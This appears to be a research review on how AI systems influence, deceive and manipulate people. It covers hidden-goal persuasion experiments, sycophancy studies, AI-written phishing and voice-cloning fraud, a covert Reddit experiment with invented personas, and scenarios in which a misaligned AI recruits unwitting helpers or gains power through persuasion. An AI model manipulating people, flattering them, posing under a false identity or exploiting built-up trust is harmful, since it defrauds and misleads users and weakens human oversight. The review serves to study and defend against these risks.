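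The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it won extra signatures mainly among people who did. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because supporters have little room to agree more strongly and may have lacked only a reason to act that day. Some people may also have signed because they found it awkward to refuse after a friendly chat. Their signatures would be weak evidence of conviction, but the effect would still be relevant to fraud, since fraudsters also rely on politeness.

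An AI that needs a helper may therefore not have to change anyone's mind. To get a company's confidential files, for example, it would probably do better to approach an employee who already resents the company than one who is merely open to argument.

### Nine studies in three countries

In Google DeepMind's nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour one of two investment funds. In one version, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't specify tactics and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

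The control group read cards that argued for one side, so the experiment measured only the effect of a conversation beyond that of reading one-sided arguments. This comparison is stricter than those in most persuasion experiments.

Afterwards, participants could act on each subject in two ways. They could take a further step, such as asking to see an adviser, and they could also give up some or all of a small bonus, worth up to £3 in the UK. The charities, funds and food supplements were made up, but participants did not know this when they chose.

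| Subject | Beliefs | Taking a further step | Using bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards | Signing a petition: both beat the cards | Donating to a campaign group: no clear difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards | Asking to see a financial adviser: no clear difference | Investing the bonus: both beat the cards |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more beliefs than the cards; the other version strengthened fewer | Asking to see a health adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial of a supplement: no clear difference |

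The AI changed beliefs more often than behavior, and it clearly beat the cards on only two of the six actions. It did best in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through the technical details may have engaged people more deeply than cards could. If so, some of the effect may have come from better understanding.

The weak results in health do not show that people are harder to influence about their health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other subjects, and its safety training may have made it more cautious.

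People in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, while the British and American results were often similar. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action, although fewer of them became more confident in their existing view, which is another sign that people's actions and opinions can change separately. But these comparisons combined the experimental groups, so they show how often people acted, not how much the AI increased that rate. The gap could partly reflect how much a bonus of 180 rupees means to an Indian participant, or how people in each country respond to requests from researchers.

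### More manipulation, little extra effect

Another AI model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. A model with a hidden goal therefore sometimes manipulates people even when nobody tells it to.

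The additional manipulation made little difference. On policy, the two versions were about equally effective. In finance, the manipulative version did better only at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. In health, it was better at influencing beliefs but not actions.

People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged an opposing group or made them distrust their surroundings. The appeals to fear may not have caused the smaller change, because the AI may have tried to frighten people who were already resisting.

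### Advice from an assistant with a hidden aim

Many people now ask an AI what to buy or how to handle a quarrel. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when the AI secretly tries to steer them toward a bad choice. They gave 233 people imaginary situations, such as shopping for a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers were one that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one that was cheap at first but required a costly subscription.

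Participants rated the options, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the model tried to help. A second had a hidden target among the harmful options and earned 100 imaginary points for steering the participant to it. A third had the same target and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. With the helpful version, they switched in 28.3% of cases according to the paper's results section, or 35.8% according to its abstract. Both figures are more than 20 percentage points below the rate for the manipulative versions. In the emotional situations, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative versions and 12.8% for the helpful one. The list of strategies made almost no difference, and the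 extra tactics in the DeepMind studies had also added little.

Most participants still found the manipulative versions helpful. In the financial group, 87% found the version with only a hidden target helpful, compared with 98% for the honest version. Without being asked about motives, 13% of those who used the hidden-target version mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those who used the version with the strategies. The strategies may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

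The effects are large, but the participants chose for an imaginary person among unbranded products they had never seen. They had no money at stake and little reason to prefer one option strongly. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health problems to protect them, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate. The study is best read as a warning about advice people ask for on matters they know little about.

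### Acts that nobody has tested

No participant in these experiments was asked to make a large sacrifice, break the law or do anything plainly harmful. The largest sacrifice requested was a few pounds that the participant had just received. The petitions were lawful and mostly came from respectable charities. No ethics committee would let researchers test how many people an AI could persuade to sabotage a laboratory or steal from an employer.

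The 19.7 points can't be applied to such acts. Someone who knowingly commits a crime risks prison and has to overcome their conscience, so there may be very few people close enough to committing one for a seven-minute chat to change their decision.

However, an act that is easy for the person who does it can be disastrous for somebody else. An accounts clerk can approve a fraudulent invoice with one click, which is about as much trouble as signing a petition. A clerk who believes the invoice is genuine also has no moral reason to refuse. The petition results are therefore a better guide to what unwitting helpers might do than to what knowing ones might. Even for unwitting helpers the guide is imperfect, because the clerk has an employer's rules to follow and colleagues to ask.

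### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to spend time on the subject, an advantage that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs.

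The effect was about a tenth as large as that of a single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the issue, eight weeks of hints would have moved 1% of voters, too few to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation would have moved 21%.

Part of the reason was lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% still never saw it mentioned.

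Lack of opportunity does not fully explain the smaller effect, because even among people the chatbot did argue with, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably also faded before the final survey, since it was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous day.

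People in the group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might get a larger effect, but it would risk losing customers and being caught. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

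This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results exaggerate how much a chatbot can change people's politics. It is weaker evidence about decisions that users bring to the chatbot themselves. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. But an accounts clerk who asks an assistant whether to pay an invoice has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

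### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

If AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, someone would probably have used it to gain an advantage by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of this in politics and on social media and found none. Tadepalli argues that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode" because participants volunteer their attention, don't hold their views strongly and trust the AI by default, whereas people outside experiments can ignore it.

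Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. They also did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted, whereas a late swing caused by advertising should have helped them. This is weak evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation, because an advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections. Election results and polling errors also have too many causes to isolate the effect of one tool.

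Results from chatbots that texted voters are more informative. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Even on the very generous assumption that every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, the campaign would have gained 1.7% of 21 points, or about 0.36 points. That is fewer than four votes for every thousand people it texted. This is a rough estimate from two different settings, but it shows how a powerful conversation can have a tiny effect on an electorate when few people reply.

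Simon makes a related point about cost. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods, a saving of only a quarter to a half.

Tadepalli's other evidence concerns foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five operations, none of which reached a substantial real audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

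This evidence is a good case against the fear that AI has already been swinging elections, but an AI that needs only one helper doesn't have to persuade many people. Of the voters who answered the campaign's chatbot, 10–20% kept talking for an hour or more. If a campaign texted a million people, roughly 1,700 to 3,400 would talk for that long. That is a negligible share of the electorate, but it would give someone looking for one person to do a job many possible recruits.

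### Three replies to the sceptics

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of the sceptical case. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) defines persuasion to include building relationships, deceiving people and starting movements. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments.

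**Slow adoption** is part of the reason. Programmers took up AI very quickly, and salespeople would probably have done the same if it could do most of their work as well as they can. Linch finds that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. The AI may not be good enough, or sales departments may be cautious, since a programmer can test code before using it but a salesperson may lose a customer by experimenting. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about present effects than about present ability, and it gives little assurance about next year.

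**Ethical limits** could make experiments understate the danger, because researchers normally cannot let an AI invent a tragic past or exploit somebody's grief, as a criminal could. Linch points to a covert experiment on Reddit in which GPT-4o lied freely about who it was and did better against human writers than it had in OpenAI's own tests. The DeepMind and Sabour studies suggest otherwise, since extra manipulation added little in both. But they covered only a handful of tactics in single sessions with strangers, and did not test threats, months of friendship or a forged message from the boss.

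Effects may also be hard to detect. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants and a control group to find a small effect they had caused themselves, and an outsider watching an election has no control group. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and people influenced by an assistant may think they reached the conclusion on their own. This difficulty can explain why nobody has noticed small effects on elections, but an AI with overwhelming powers of persuasion would surely have produced some visible results.

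Crimes against individuals are easier to miss, because they do not show up in polls. Tadepalli set aside most forms of influence outside politics and social media. UK AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists some of them, including state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get jobs in Western companies. These cases show that people who want to misuse AI have found it worth trying, although, as UK AISI points out, we can't judge from them how effective the AI's influence was.

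### The forecast of superhuman persuasion

Present failures would matter less if AI were about to become much better at influencing people. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, considers it reasonably likely that AI will soon far exceed the best human persuaders. Linch means an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, at diplomacy, not a sentence that works like hypnosis. Such a system might win over a general by creating the impression that all the other generals support a coup, without making a good argument for one.

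Linch thinks this ability would be important in many of the earliest ways an AI might take control from humans. It could do great damage even without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs while governments are deciding how to handle powerful AI, or by locking in values that people would have rejected on reflection.

Powerful misaligned AIs might also overcome the problem of getting people's attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that tries to influence a politician both directly and through their allies, voters and social media feed. It is harder for a person to ignore everyone they trust and everything they read than a text message from a stranger. However, the scenario assumes that AI already influences most of what people see. Politicians also have long experience of advisers with their own agendas, and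 can usually cope as long as they understand the subject well enough to recognize bad advice.

Whether such persuaders arrive soon depends partly on whether developers can train models to persuade. AI has improved fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Tadepalli sees persuasion as a test of whether that progress carries over to tasks without clear answers, and considers the lack of real-world results a bad sign. But some kinds of persuasion are easy to score. A company can record whether a customer buys or a donor gives, and train a model on millions of such outcomes. Feedback on winning over a general is much harder to get, because there are few generals and the attempt may take months.

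After evidence in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could do that research without people. If superhuman persuasion arrives later, the first systems to have it will already be very capable in other ways, and the failure of a campaign chatbot in 2026 will be a poor guide to what they can do.

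## False identities and false authority

Someone who could never be persuaded to send money to a stranger may do it at once if they think their boss is asking. People often do what a manager, doctor or police officer asks without needing reasons, so an AI that uses a false identity can get what it wants with much less persuasion. Long before AI could hold a conversation, psychologists and hoaxers had shown how far people will go in obeying someone who appears to have authority.

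### Obedience before AI

In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other person was acting. In the first version, all 40 volunteers went to at least 300 volts, and 26 (65%) went to 450.

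AI usually gives instructions from a distance, so two later versions of Milgram's experiment are more relevant here. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to 450 volts, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. When two experimenters gave opposite orders, no volunteer went to 450 volts.

The psychologist Gina Perry later went through Milgram's archive and found that the experimenter had often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real. Those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project, not because they were obeying orders.

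Still, the basic result has held up in partial replications. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but stopped everyone at 150 volts, for ethical reasons. At that point 70% were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. A Polish team got 90% of its 80 participants to a similar point in 2017.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested obedience in a real workplace. A stranger telephoned 22 hospital nurses, said he was a doctor, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum dose of 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the pills, which were actually harmless, before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse, which suggests that people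 are poor judges of how they would behave.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977. They used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once, so we can't tell whether knowing the drug or having someone to ask made the difference.

The worst examples are real crimes, not research. Between 1994 and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer phoned restaurants and shops in small American towns, accused an employee of a crime, and persuaded managers to strip-search the employee. People reported more than 70 such calls in 30 states. At a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in 2004, the call lasted about three hours. The assistant manager brought in her fiancé to watch an 18-year-old employee, and he sexually assaulted the employee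 on the caller's instructions.

That call ended after another employee refused to take part. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that her boss had been asleep. Police arrested a suspect and the calls stopped, though a jury later acquitted him.

Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so these cases can't tell us what share of people would obey such a caller.

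### How the deception works

A social engineer usually learns something about the target, adopts an identity, gives a reason for urgency or secrecy, and then makes the request. The invented story that makes the request seem legitimate is called a pretext.

The restaurant caller needed to learn very little. In Kentucky he gave a vague description of a young woman, and the assistant manager supplied the name. More careful fraudsters read staff pages and social media, which takes time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, spent about 23 minutes per person researching targets by hand. Their AI tool did this research without help, producing an accurate, useful profile for 88% of its targets and profiling the wrong person for 4%.

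A foreign fraudster posing as an American bank clerk once needed good English and a convincing accent. AI can now supply both. It can also copy a particular person's voice from less than 30 seconds of recording, according to the survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026).

The excuses fraudsters give for **urgency and secrecy** have changed less with AI. A deadline leaves the target no time to think, and a demand for secrecy keeps them from asking a colleague. Fraudsters cited secret business deals and relatives in trouble long before AI. However, a conversational AI can answer doubts as they come up, with many targets at once.

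The requests are also much the same as before, such as opening a link, revealing a code or making a payment. The main change is that attackers can send them to more people. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a target and write the email by hand, while their tool did both for roughly four cents.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has run several of the best-known phishing trials. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that 30–44% of people clicked a link in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

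A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had apparently closed. For the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. Of those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that the AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

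The AI's tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks. The experts wrote one email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The participants also had reason to expect emails about their field from strangers. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity during the study, so some of those who didn't click may never have seen the email.

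Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. These emails were not based on research about each recipient, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently fallen for a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

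Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest trial of personalised AI phishing (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). They sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's security training.

| Type of email | People emailed | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
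| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The AI's 10% is far below the 54% in Heiding's trial. The university had sent everyone a warning and training materials a week before the first emails, and some of the addresses may no longer have been in use. Czybik and colleagues also used small models that they could run on their own computer, as a criminal avoiding detection might. The 10% is probably the better guide to what a cheap mass campaign can achieve against an organisation that trains its staff, but it is probably too low for a strong model writing to people who have had no warning.

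The human-written emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, so AI's tie with experts in 2024 may not hold for weaker models or against more careful human work. AI gave no advantage when the email was generic. It helped by making it affordable to research thousands of people individually, at about three cents per email.

The university let all the emails past its spam filter, which gave the attackers an advantage in the trial, though it may not have been a large one. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails against the university's security systems, only 1 of 3,949 was flagged.

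More personal information did not always make the emails more effective. People with little or a moderate amount of information about them online clicked about 12% of the time, and those with the most clicked significantly less often. When the AI had a lot of material, it tended to paraphrase it and stray from the subject, which made the emails less specific. People with large public profiles may also be more used to getting messages from strangers.

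Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. The most detailed emails mentioned a real colleague and a shared project. With each extra level of detail, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. But people became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request came through a channel their workplace would not use. The participants knew every email was fake, so their answers are better evidence of what makes a story believable than of how often people would click.

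In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated AI-written phishing emails based on social media posts as less suspicious on average than harmless emails. They rated real spear-phishing emails as clearly more suspicious than harmless ones.

### How many emails it takes

As with Yudkowsky's night janitor, an attacker may need only one person to comply. With Czybik's 10% click rate, the chance of at least one click from 44 personalised AI emails is

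1 − (1 − 0.1)^44 ≈ 99%.

At three cents each, the emails cost $1.32. For the same chance, a generic email with a 4% click rate would have to go to 113 people, and personal emails written by humans would have to go to only 17. Czybik and colleagues took about seven minutes to write each of theirs, so AI saves about two hours of work for a criminal who wants one click at one university. It makes much more difference to someone who wants to attack a thousand universities, or who can't write a convincing email at all.

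The attacker also needs more than a click to steal anything. Suppose that one in ten people who click enter a password, and that half of those passwords get the attacker past any remaining checks (both numbers are invented). Each email then has a 0.5% chance of success, and all 44 together have only a 20% chance. Reaching 99% would take about 920 emails, which would still cost less than $30.

These chances would be lower if a recipient raised the alarm, and 44 colleagues who receive an odd email on the same morning may well mention it to each other.

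### Copied voices and faces

Voice fraud used to need a person on every call. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI voices could replace that person. They gave each of 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The figure reached 36% for a scam that used the cloned voice of a sister in trouble.

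These numbers probably differ from the share of people who would become victims of a real call. Counting "unsure" as compliance raises them, and the participants were judging a call to an imaginary person. Someone who hears what seems to be their own sister crying might be much more likely to pay, or might ask a question that the caller can't answer. Hofling's nurses are a reminder that people can overestimate or underestimate how likely they are to comply.

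Listening for a robotic voice offers little protection. According to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, people correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time but also mistook most of the human voices for AI. They seem to have been suspicious of everyone. People who often used AI were no better at telling the difference. Bhatti (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, also found that judging callers by how they sound is unreliable.

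The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones, so Heiding and colleagues think the main danger for now is that AI makes scams cheaper to run. They estimate that a human scammer paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while some AI systems would make a profit of $1–3 an hour. Building the system would cost about $16,000, which would take months of non-stop calling to earn back. The saving would also be smaller for the many fraudulent call centres in countries where wages are far lower than in America.

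Criminals have already used copied voices and faces to steal large sums. In 2019 an executive at a British energy firm sent about $243,000 to fraudsters after hearing what seemed to be the voice of the parent company's German chief executive.

The best-known case came in 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million, and learned of the fraud only when he contacted head office.

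Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had apparently prepared the video beforehand from public recordings, and that the employee had hardly interacted with the others. The fraud could therefore work without an AI that could improvise a meeting. But it depended on the employee being able to move $25 million without confirmation from anyone outside the call. Calling a known number to check the request might have prevented the transfer.

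In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor set up an account on the messaging app Signal and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voice messages. According to a State Department cable, the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts. American officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

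Unlike an ordinary pensioner, a foreign minister has staff who can call the State Department to check who is contacting them. A failed attempt on five people is also weak evidence of how likely an attempt on five hundred would be to succeed. Cases like these reach the news because of the sums or names involved, so they don't show how often such impersonation works.

### What the official figures show

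The FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These complaints accounted for about 2% of all complaints to its internet crime centre and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

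The FBI says the AI figures may be too low. A victim who can't tell that a voice or an email came from an AI has no reason to mention AI in a complaint, and many victims never file one. The figures also can't show how much money criminals would have stolen without AI.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) also shows that complaints about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. Cheap AI-generated voices and fluent messages could have contributed. But complaints about phishing and spoofing fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while AI was becoming much better at writing such messages. Perhaps fewer people recognized the messages as phishing, or perhaps criminals moved on to other methods. Reports of phishing have not obviously surged, despite the click rates in the trials.

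### AI accounts with invented lives

A false identity can also make an argument more persuasive. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the forum had 3.8 million users when researchers from the University of Zurich chose it for a secret experiment.

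Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on Reddit from accounts that posed as ordinary users. In some, the AI claimed personal experience that made its argument harder to dismiss. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

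The researchers compared three kinds of comment. The first came from a model that saw only the post. For the second, another model first guessed traits such as age, gender and political views from the user's past posts. The third came from a model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher reviewed each comment before it was posted.

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The team's draft gave rates of about 18% for the personalised comments, 17% for the plain ones, 9% for those from the specially trained model and 3% for human comments. Personalisation added very little, as in the British experiments on political persuasion.

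These people had not volunteered for a study or been paid, which makes the result a useful check on laboratory work. But they had come to the forum to hear the other side, so they were easier to persuade than most people. The human average presumably also included many quick, low-effort replies. The team did not randomly assign which comments would include an invented life story, so it is unclear how much the false identities helped, and the AI might have done just as well by arguing honestly.

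Although users did not complain about the accounts, Reddit's automatic spam filters caught 21 of the 34 and hid them from other users, according to 404 Media. This did not expose the experiment.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. They objected mainly that nobody had consented. People had discussed painful subjects with what they took to be a fellow survivor, and a model had searched their past posts for personal traits. The researchers had also falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent, apparently so that it would not refuse.

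The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which they argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. They had some reason for secrecy, since people who know they are arguing with an AI may respond differently, and real manipulators would not announce themselves. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team decided not to publish the results, and Reddit threatened legal action.

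Researchers who need secrecy can still ask people to join a study and then deceive them about its details. Heiding's phishing trial did this with an ethics board's approval and gave participants a full explanation afterwards. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on an archive of the same forum without posting anything. Testing on an archive is much safer, but it can't show whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

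## Building trust and attachment over time

An AI assistant that someone uses every day has months to change their mind, while a stranger on Reddit usually gets one reply. The assistant can be honest and helpful for nearly all of that time. It could learn what the person wants and fears, and become useful or even dear to them, until they hardly check its advice.

It is sensible to check an AI assistant less often once it has a good record. In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper checks half of a new assistant's answers, then only one in twenty after a year without mistakes. The chance of a bad answer going unchecked rises from 50% to 95%. If a fraud requires three bad answers to go unchecked, its chance of success rises from about 13% to 86%. The year of good answers is evidence of how the assistant handles ordinary questions, but it is poor evidence of how it will handle a question where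 a bad answer would serve the assistant's goals or those of whoever controls it.

Romance fraudsters build this kind of trust on purpose, often chatting for weeks before they mention money. Trust can also grow without anyone planning to exploit it, because companies train models on users' approval, and users tend to approve of an AI that is pleasant and agrees with them. A flattering model goes along with whatever each user already believes, so it pushes different people in different directions. But a fraudster's chatbot, or a misaligned AI with a plan, has to stop agreeing at some point and ask for something.

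### What an AI can learn about someone

UK AISI concluded from a study using a guessing game that models can infer hidden personal facts about people.

A model probably learns more about a user when it is instructed to draw out information. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had a GPT-4 chatbot estimate people's scores on five standard personality traits. When it was instructed to draw out relevant information, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's actual scores and accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people. When it behaved like an ordinary assistant, the correlation was only 0.12. People found the probing chatbot just as natural and pleasant as one instructed to chat more naturally, so they would have had little reason to become guarded.

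Giving an AI personal details about someone added very little to its persuasiveness in the political experiments, and did little to build trust in a Google DeepMind study. In that study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had no information about them. People felt closer to all three versions as the days passed, and personalisation made no clear difference to how close they felt.

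Participants also rated the AI as more competent each day and became more willing to take its advice, again with all three versions. The changes were small, and since everyone in the study talked to an AI, some of the increase could have come from people getting used to the daily survey.

The researchers separately tested how critically people treated the AI's suggestions. The AI proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and people had to choose the plausible ones. Those who had used a personalised version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. But the researchers ran this test only on the last day, so it can't show whether people had become less critical over the week.

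People who used the version with memory, or the version that knew nothing about them, ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice. This could matter more than a small gain in trust, because someone who consults only an AI has no one else who might object to its advice. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment could talk to colleagues, and nearly all of them avoided giving the overdose.

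### Flattery and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, the flattery and agreement that training for approval encourages. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. Reddit voters can be wrong, but this result suggests that the models are not much use for judging users' quarrels.

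In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. In a related experiment with imaginary quarrels, flattering replies had much the same effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. A label saying "written by AI" may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

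*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. By the end, people with a flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also more likely to say they would act on its advice, and slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.7 for people who had a neutral AI. They did not spend less time with other people. The AI made people feel understood even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

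In another experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. If a company lets users choose, many will probably choose flattery.

These findings make flattery an awkward tool for someone who wants to use an AI to push an agenda. Flattery earns the AI trust and repeat visits, but only as long as the AI takes the user's side. The experiments did not test how much of that trust would remain if the AI began arguing for something the user did not want.

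### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran a longer study of attachment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the study, mostly general products such as ChatGPT.

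The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that goes with companion-like behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in fixed amounts to make five versions, ranging from very warm to very cold. They randomly assigned people to a version and to either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

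| What people rated | Average lead of the warm versions | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Little change |
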